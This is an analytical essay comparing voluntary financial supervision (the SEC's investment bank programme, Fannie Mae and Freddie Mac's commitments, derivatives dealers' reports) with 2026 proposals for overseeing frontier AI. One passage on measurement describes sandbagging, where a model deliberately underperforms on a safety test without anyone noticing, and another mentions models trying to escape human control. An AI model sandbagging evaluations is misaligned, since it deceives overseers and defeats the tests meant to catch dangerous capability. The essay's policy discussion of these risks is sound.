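The other four firms stayed in the programme six months longer. On 15 September 2008 Lehman announced that it would file for bankruptcy, and Merrill Lynch agreed to sell itself to Bank of America. On 21 September the Federal Reserve approved applications from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley to become bank holding companies, which put them under its compulsory supervision. Cox closed the programme five days later, when there were no firms left in it to supervise.

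### How much voluntariness explains

Cox blamed the firms' freedom to leave, which he said "diminished the perceived mandate" of the programme (SEC, *Statement of Chairman Cox on IG Reports Regarding CSE Program*, 2008). The audit gives him some support, as it found that staff acted as though they had no mandate to demand more capital from Bear Stearns while its capital ratio stayed above 10%. The inspector general knew of only one case in which a firm reported that its ratio had fallen below 10% or might do so, and staff acted reasonably in that case. Staff seem to have been willing to enforce the ratio set in the rules but reluctant to demand more than it required.

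But the SEC had more power than Cox's statement implies. It could have argued that Bear Stearns' weak mortgage controls justified limits on the firm's mortgage business. Leaving the program would have been expensive for Bear Stearns, which would have lost its lower capital deductions and might have faced trouble in Europe. All five firms stayed in the program until they failed, sold themselves or became bank groups. SEC staff also didn't need a statute to urge Bear Stearns to raise capital.

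The SEC wasn't much firmer where it did have legal authority. In the same years it required 146 broker-dealers to file information about risks elsewhere in their groups. The SEC Office of Inspector General found that nearly a third of these firms had not filed, and that staff studied the filings of only six firms in depth. This is some of the best evidence against Cox's explanation, because the same division neglected its work even when firms had no right to refuse.

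Compulsory supervision of commercial banks didn't prevent failures either. Cox testified that the SEC had borrowed its capital and liquidity measures from commercial banking, "with unfortunate results similar to those experienced in the commercial bank sector". He pointed to the failures of the mortgage lender IndyMac and 11 other banks and thrifts that year. Two days after he testified, Washington Mutual, also under compulsory federal supervision, became the largest bank failure in American history.

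"Similar" is a little generous to the SEC, since all five of its firms lost their independence or changed their legal form, while most commercial banks survived. But that doesn't show that commercial banks had better supervisors, because they also had insured deposits, which are less likely to be withdrawn within a week, and could borrow from the Federal Reserve. Bear Stearns could not borrow from it directly, so its emergency loan had to go through JPMorgan.

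The voluntary design better explains why the terms were so generous. The SEC had to attract firms, so it offered them lower capital deductions and promised secrecy. A regulator with compulsory powers could have refused both, although bank regulators were also moving towards letting large banks use their own models. The SEC may have been too generous even for a voluntary scheme, given how much the firms wanted to satisfy the Europeans.

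Some critics go further and say the 2004 bargain caused the crisis by removing a limit on debt. Lee Pickard, a former SEC official who helped write the earlier rule, told ProPublica that the agency "gave up the very protections that caused these firms to go under". The old rule capped a broker-dealer's debt at 15 times its net capital, but it let firms choose a different test with no such cap. The cap applied only to the broker-dealer, while Bear Stearns' ratio of 33 to 1 was for the whole group, so the two aren't directly comparable. Looser capital rules may well have done harm, but the removal of the 15-to-1 limit is weak evidence of that.

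Cox also had a reason to blame the law, since the alternative was to blame the agency he ran. As late as July 2008 he told Congress that the SEC's efforts, including this programme, had "gone far" to adapt regulation to modern conditions, though he was already asking for a compulsory version. The SEC did need clearer powers, as Cox said, but Bear Stearns would probably still have collapsed if Congress had made the existing programme compulsory in 2004 with the same tests and about 25 staff.

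In the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, Congress abolished another optional SEC scheme for investment bank groups, according to the outline of the act in University of Cincinnati College of Law's *Title VI*. The act also created a new optional scheme, set out in the U.S. Code's *Securities holding companies*. A securities group that needs a supervisor to satisfy foreign law can register with the Federal Reserve, which then has statutory power over it. The act also made it harder to leave Federal Reserve supervision. A large bank group that took government capital in the crisis, as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley did, normally stays under the Federal Reserve even if it gives up its bank.

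### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's six promises

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac made their voluntary commitments in October 2000, while Richard Baker, who chaired the House subcommittee that oversaw them, was trying to pass a law to tighten their regulation. Freddie Mac negotiated the deal with Baker, according to unnamed sources in American Banker's *Freddie, No. 2 Mortgage Player, Gets Credit for Disclosure Deal*. Fannie Mae officials "went berserk" when they heard about it, but agreed at the last moment.

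Frame and Wall (2002), economists who assessed the deal for the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, describe six commitments. These included publishing how much each company might lose if interest rates moved sharply or more borrowers defaulted, and obtaining a yearly credit rating that ignored any government help. Each company would also keep enough liquidity for three months and apply an interim capital test. Congress had ordered a permanent test in 1992, but the regulator still hadn't finished it, so the voluntary commitment provided a capital test sooner.

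The sixth commitment was to issue subordinated debt, which a company repays only after its other debts. Buyers of this debt are among the first to lose money if the company fails, so they should demand a higher interest rate as soon as they suspect trouble, and anyone can see that rate. The weakness was that investors widely expected the government to rescue both companies. When it did in 2008, it protected the holders of this debt too.

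Fannie Mae (2001) boasted that its regulator published its examination results every year, while banks' results stayed secret. ALTA's *Baker Lays Out Rationale Behind Bill To Enhance Oversight Of Fannie Mae* (2001) reports that Baker praised the commitments but kept pressing for a law. In July 2002, while other members of Congress were proposing to end Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac's exemption from SEC registration, the two companies promised to register voluntarily. Fannie Mae registered in March 2003, but Freddie Mac's accounts were so disordered that it couldn't finish registering until July 2008.

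None of the six promises covered the accuracy of the accounts. In 2003, Freddie Mac revealed that it had understated its profits by about $5 billion and made them look steadier than they were. In December 2004, the SEC's chief accountant told Fannie Mae to correct its accounts too, and the company eventually cut its past profits by $6.3 billion. By then, Fannie Mae had registered with the SEC and had to follow its ordinary reporting rules, which protected investors much more firmly than a pledge to be more open.

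Both companies suspended their subordinated debt programmes when the accounting problems emerged, according to National Mortgage News' *GSEs Renew Sub Debt Commitments*. Investors therefore lost a promised source of information when they most needed it. In September 2005 the regulator replaced the promises with formal agreements. ALTA's *OFHEO Reaches Agreements With Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac On Subordinated Debt, Disclosures* (2005) quotes the regulator's acting director describing a change from "voluntary actions to a set of enforceable commitments".

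In July 2008, Congress passed a stronger law that created a new regulator and made SEC registration compulsory. The government took over both companies about five weeks later, so the law came too late for anyone to tell whether it could have kept them out of trouble.

### The derivatives dealers' reports

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on the price of something else, such as a share or an interest rate. In the early 1990s American securities firms arranged many of these contracts privately, through affiliates outside the SEC's direct control. In April 1994 Seltzer (1994) wrote on behalf of the leading dealers among these firms, offering to follow a voluntary system of oversight. The next month the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, called for federal regulation of these affiliates. The SEC then brought six of the firms together to work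 out a voluntary plan.

The firms announced the voluntary scheme in March 1995, soon after derivatives losses bankrupted Orange County in California and destroyed the British bank Barings. The Los Angeles Times' *Derivatives Sellers Agree to Police Themselves* (1995) reported that the firms hoped to head off a crackdown by Congress. The SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, was content to do without a new law, partly because he "would not know precisely what to ask for". This is a reasonable argument for starting with a voluntary scheme in a new field, provided that someone uses the reports to work out what to ask for.

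Each firm agreed to report its 20 largest exposures every quarter to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, along with a model's estimate of how much the firm could lose. Firms would identify customers by code number instead of name, but regulators could ask who a customer was if the same code kept appearing. An outside auditor would check that the firm followed the agreed controls.

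Representatives John Dingell and Edward Markey praised the reporting plan in a letter from the House Committee on Commerce (1995) but asked how anyone would enforce it. They criticized the guidelines on dealing with customers more harshly. Under one guideline, a firm calculating risks for a customer "should make a good faith effort" to be accurate, and the congressmen asked when a firm would ever want to be inaccurate.

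Five of the six firms sent the reports. The sixth, CS First Boston, ran its derivatives business through an affiliate that already reported to the Bank of England. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1996) called the plan a positive step but noted that neither agency had explicit power to examine the affiliates, set their capital requirements or make them change how they worked. The plan didn't cover three insurance groups with large derivatives businesses.

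The second gap proved very costly. In 2000 Congress exempted most privately negotiated derivatives from regulation by both agencies. In September 2008 the insurer AIG needed a government rescue after selling huge amounts of credit default swaps, which are contracts that pay out if a borrower defaults. By then the market for these swaps had a face value of $58 trillion, and Cox told Congress that no regulator could require even minimal disclosure in it.

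The Dodd-Frank Act made dealers report their trades to central databases, which also publish prices for many of them. Most of this reporting began around the end of 2012. But the act left derivatives based on single shares and bonds to the SEC, which adopted capital and margin rules for their dealers only in 2019 and didn't start receiving trade reports until November 2021. Eight months earlier, the investment firm Archegos had collapsed and cost its banks more than $10 billion. It had used these derivatives to build enormous positions at several banks, none of which knew the full size of Archegos's bets. The code numbers of 1995 were meant to catch this kind of concentration.

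### The three transitions compared

| | Investment banks | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Derivatives dealers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed the voluntary scheme? | The SEC, after requests from the firms | Freddie Mac and Representative Baker; Fannie Mae agreed reluctantly | Leading securities firms, then the SEC |
| Did they offer it to avert legislation? | Not in the US; the firms wanted to satisfy European rules | Probably, though Baker kept seeking a law | Yes, according to press reports |
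| What did it reveal? | Monthly finances and risk estimates, to the SEC only | Possible losses and credit ratings, to the public | Largest exposures and possible losses, to two agencies |
| What triggered the mandate? | The collapses of 2008 | Accounting failures, then the mortgage crisis | The 2008 crisis, especially credit default swaps |
| How long did the change take? | 4 years to Federal Reserve supervision of the last two firms; 6 to the 2010 law | 5 years to enforceable agreements; almost 8 to the 2008 law | 15 years to the law; nearly 18 to the first compulsory trade reports |

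Congress passed all the laws in the table between July 2008 and July 2010, in response to the same financial crisis, so the three cases are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. Without that crisis, some of the voluntary schemes might have lasted much longer, and a different kind of crisis might have discredited a mandatory regime instead.

These cases also can't show how often voluntary supervision fails, because lawmakers replaced all of these schemes. In the 1950s, Texas bankers stopped window dressing after the Dallas Fed spoke to them, without any new law. Voluntary schemes that work this quietly are easy to overlook. A fair estimate of the failure rate would start from a list of every voluntary scheme, including those still running and those that ended because they were no longer needed.

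It's also hard to tell whether the voluntary schemes delayed the laws. The derivatives dealers wanted to avoid legislation and did so for 15 years, but this might have happened without their scheme, because Levitt was unsure what to ask for and Congress chose to loosen the rules in 2000. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were powerful lobbyists and might have delayed legislation even without their six promises.

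## How far the financial comparison holds for AI

In 2026, the heads of two leading AI companies and several outside experts proposed copying institutions that oversee brokers, auditors and aircraft makers. Their plans differ most on whether anyone could stop a company from releasing a model.

### Four proposals

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that American brokers must join and fund, and that polices them under SEC supervision. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, which he published in July, proposes that developers begin by voluntarily sharing models with the new body up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a frontier model would have to pass them before going on sale in the United States. Hassabis doesn't say who would decide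 that the tests were good enough, or by when, so a company that preferred the voluntary stage could prolong it by finding fault with the tests.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers the example of aviation. In June, his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for compulsory outside tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), which accompanied the essay, is more tentative. It offers several ways to block or deter a release and says policymakers could begin with a lighter one. It also suggests letting the agency act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation or a finding that a company's models, as deployed, pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Aviation rules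 are stricter, since a new airliner can't carry passengers until the regulator has certified it.

Brundage and colleagues want a non-profit to supervise private AI auditors. The non-profit could fine auditors or withdraw their accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. Several governments could appoint and remove its board members, so that no single government controlled it.

Dean Ball's plan, published in Hyperdimensional in June, would also rely on private auditors licensed by the government. They would examine the whole company, including how it uses AI to build better AI, instead of approving each model. Ball argues that models are a poor target for regulation because labs produce so many of them, and because a model's weights may one day change every hour. Ball discloses in the essay that he was about to join OpenAI, which has a direct interest in the outcome.

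| | Hassabis | Amodei and Anthropic | Brundage and colleagues | Ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is compulsory? | Nothing at first; later, passing the tests | Outside evaluation, published risk reports, incident reports | Standards for accredited auditors; buyers, insurers or lawmakers could demand audits | Certification, unless the government chooses to reward it instead |
| Who pays? | Mostly the industry | Undecided; perhaps government or a common industry fund | Undecided; they want alternatives to payment by the audited company | Not stated |
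| Who sees the results? | Not stated | The public sees summaries and the evaluator's review; the evaluator sees the full reports | The company's board and sometimes regulators see the full report; the public sees a summary | Not stated |
| Who can stop a release? | No one at first; later, a model that failed could not go on sale | The government, possibly only through a court | No one | No one directly, but losing a compulsory certificate could shut a company out |

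Governments have considered or adopted versions of these ideas. Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was considering such a body, though the Accord the administration announced in September was voluntary. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, a House bill called the FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers hire licensed auditors who report to federal overseers. Connecticut has passed a law for a pilot in which up to five approved organisations can certify AI companies.

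### Measuring a bank and measuring a model

Accountants measure almost everything in money, as of an agreed date. Supervisors can also compare banks in a stress test because every bank takes the "same test at the same time" (Systemic Risk Centre, 2026). AI has no equivalent yet. Brundage and colleagues say that nobody has produced audit criteria that are both detailed enough and widely accepted. If one company's safeguards block 90% of attacks and another's block 95%, a reader can't tell which are better unless both faced the same attacks. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) complains that OpenAI's proposal for federal rules explains in far more detail how the rules would override state laws than how anyone would measure the risks.

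A standards body could solve part of this by giving every developer the same tests. But Hassabis also wants to update the tests perhaps every quarter, so models that passed in March and September might have faced different ones. Regulators would have to give up some comparability to keep the tests hard enough.

The lack of agreed measures is a weaker argument for delaying mandatory AI safety testing than it may seem. Congress made audits compulsory in 1933, when companies still had wide freedom in valuing their assets. However, accountants could at least count a company's cash, while nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI model would try to escape human control.

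AI findings also go out of date faster. Suppose an auditor examines a developer's models every January and reports in March. Someone who reads the latest report the following February is relying on 13-month-old evidence, and a developer that releases a model every three months has released four more since the examination. Banks can deteriorate quickly too, which is one reason supervisors want quarterly reports as well as examinations. More frequent reporting would help with AI for the same reason.

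Financial history is least useful when the model itself may behave differently under examination. Bankers had to arrange window dressing, and somebody usually knew about it. A model may sandbag, meaning that it deliberately does badly on a test to avoid crossing a safety threshold, without anyone at the company intending or noticing it. Requiring executives to certify the results, as Congress did for company accounts in 2002, would not prevent this.

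### What a government can offer or withhold

National banks accepted examiners in return for a charter. A modern bank also gets deposit insurance, and would struggle to keep its customers without it. A supervisor can therefore threaten to take away something the bank needs.

AI developers don't need a federal charter, so a government that wants them to volunteer has to offer something else. Ball suggests government contracts or protection from some lawsuits. Like the SEC's 2004 bargain with the investment banks, protection from lawsuits would weaken one safeguard to obtain another, because people harmed by a certified model would find it harder to get compensation. Anthropic opposes this protection, saying that complying with a federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity.

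Access to the American market gives the government far more leverage, which it used against Anthropic in June 2026 without a published test or an appeal. A statute might therefore do more to protect developers from misuse of the government's power than to increase that power.

### Who bears the loss

Private lawsuits have helped to enforce disclosure rules in finance, but they would do less for the third parties whom frontier AI may harm. An investor misled by a prospectus knows which company to sue and can use the share price to show the loss, whereas a hospital hit by an AI-assisted cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

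The harm could also exceed what a company can pay. Suppose a developer with $20 billion of assets has a 0.1% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. But the company can't lose more than it owns, so its expected loss is $20 million a year, or 2% of the expected harm.

The Institute for Law & AI proposes compulsory liability insurance, so that insurers risk their own money when they judge a company's safety. In the example, $100 billion of cover would raise the expected compensation to $120 million, which is still 12% of the expected harm. Insurance could work well for smaller accidents, where insurers can learn from past claims. Insurers may not want to cover the larger risks at all. Brundage and colleagues mention that insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI risks from their policies.

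### Where the experts work

A bank supervisor can train an examiner to check loan files and reserves, but the people who best understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, uses roughly $1 million a year as the cost of a good AI engineer and thinks Congress would never let civil servants earn that much.

Money wouldn't be a serious obstacle for an industry-funded body. A hundred such engineers would cost $100 million a year, which is 0.2% of revenue if split among five companies with revenue of $10 billion each. Thomas would collect the money through a levy on providers of computing power, partly so that no developer could threaten to withhold its share.

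Governments face other difficulties besides pay. Ball writes that officials hired someone with experience at OpenAI and Anthropic to run CAISI, then fired that person within days. Britain, however, has built a capable testing team at its AI Security Institute. Expertise alone isn't enough for effective oversight, as the SEC's supervision of Bear Stearns showed.

### Objections to a mandate

Many critics fear that a law would freeze bad standards in place. Amodei found this persuasive in 2023 and 2024, when a law might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks, and so supported disclosure rules first. The outdated stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac is good evidence of this problem.

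Lawmakers can reduce it by writing the goals into law and leaving the tests to a body that can change them. But Thomas points out that an industry body's easiest course would be to write one acceptable set of rules and stop. Under Thomas's plan, a government supervisor could demand a new rule by a deadline and write its own if the response was inadequate.

Companies could also capture the body that regulates them, especially if they fund it and supply its experts. FINRA's board has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and Thomas wants a similar public majority for AI. This would stop companies from outvoting the public members, but those members would still depend heavily on technical advice from people who had worked for the industry or hoped to.

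The White House could capture a regulator too. Gadinis (2026) argues in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right* that after a Supreme Court decision in June, every federal agency except the Federal Reserve answers to the president. Gadinis prefers the example of international accounting standards, which a private board writes and more than 140 jurisdictions require. The board's members work full-time and give up their ties to firms.

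That board became independent in 2001 only after the SEC refused to recognise the rules of its predecessor, which the accounting profession ran. Its success therefore supports combining private expertise with public pressure more than it supports keeping government out. A private AI board wouldn't be fully independent of the president either. Thomas explains that a government supervisor would have to approve its rules, because the Constitution limits how far Congress can hand regulatory power to private bodies.

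Compliance may cost small companies too much, which is probably one reason so many left the OTC Bulletin Board instead of filing reports. Anthropic would cover only developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. Hassabis would use test scores instead, so a small company with a very capable model would be covered. His approach is better at catching a dangerous model that was cheap to build, but it protects start-ups less.

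A mandate might also help foreign competitors. Thomas would bar American cloud companies from offering uncertified foreign models. That should cover most business use, though determined individuals could still get access. The hardest case is an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. The United States can't recall those copies or give a foreign developer much reason to submit to tests. Thomas would let companies in the United States offer only models on a government list, but people elsewhere could still use the rest.

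David Sacks mocked Amodei's plan as a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that issue driving licences. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI*, replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true, but it doesn't show how much innovation those industries lost to regulation. A more specific economic objection is that disclosure duties can discourage testing, but a law that also requires the tests largely addresses this.

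### Objections to self-regulation

Under most plans for private verification, the developer would choose and pay its own verifier. Credit-rating agencies had the same conflict of interest before 2008. Banks that created mortgage securities paid the agencies to rate them, and the agencies gave high ratings to many that later failed. The agencies also sometimes advised on how to design securities they would then rate. An AI evaluator that shared its tests in advance could similarly help a developer build a model that passed them without being safe.

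Anthropic acknowledges the danger of "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers. If a common fund covered the fees, developers would neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. An evaluator's staff might still be lenient with a company they hoped to join, so Anthropic also suggests a waiting period before they can change jobs.

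A verifier may also have only the company's own promises to check. ARI (2026), an advocacy group, says that if companies can define safety on their own terms, "there are no standards". It wants government examiners to judge from the start whether each company's framework is adequate. Ball accepts the criticism as legitimate but replies that nobody yet knows how to write excellent standards and that the leading labs are best placed to try. That is a decent reason to begin with the labs' frameworks, but it doesn't explain what would make a company improve a weak one before auditors had agreed on something better.

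Members' freedom to leave is a problem for purely voluntary schemes, but not for FINRA, because a broker that resigns can't keep dealing with the public. Hassabis's plan would have this problem only in its voluntary first stage. Defenders of a voluntary start can argue that testers need time to learn what works. The SEC's chairman made the same argument about derivatives in 1995, and Congress then took 15 years to pass a law. Congress could avoid a similar delay with AI by setting the date of the compulsory stage from the start.

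### Whether company practice becomes law

Banking rules have often followed private practice. In the 1980s, Wall Street firms adopted mathematical methods for estimating possible losses, according to *Risk Management and Regulation*. In 1995, the Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, decided to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold. Rowe writes in *A dangerous idea* that talks with practitioners had convinced supervisors that the world was changing too fast for the old approach. AI companies now similarly say that their field is changing too fast for detailed safety rules.

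Regulators who adopt an industry's methods can also adopt their faults. Many of the banks' models relied on recent market movements, so they made risk look low after a few calm years. The losses of 2008 were far larger than many banks had prepared for.

Compulsory stress tests began differently, during a crisis. In 2009, American regulators drew on banks' existing methods but imposed a common scenario. The results helped to calm investors, and many other countries then adopted stress tests without a treaty, with the Bank of England beginning regular tests in 2014. Countries did not compete to offer banks the easiest test, which is some evidence that national rules need not lead to a race to the bottom. But governments had just paid for bank rescues, and central banks were independent enough to be strict. Microsoft's *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* likewise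 notes that the benefits of stress tests vary with the conditions in which regulators run them.

AI law has mostly followed the older pattern so far. CSIS found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice became law while stricter ones failed. Gadinis says the EU copied companies' internal governance "almost intact". This exaggerates, because no company had given an outside authority the right to demand its models and fine it 3% of its turnover. Still, lawmakers short of time and expertise will probably keep borrowing from documents that companies have already written. The Accord's signatories have promised minimum internal standards, and anything they leave out of those standards could later be missing from a statute too.
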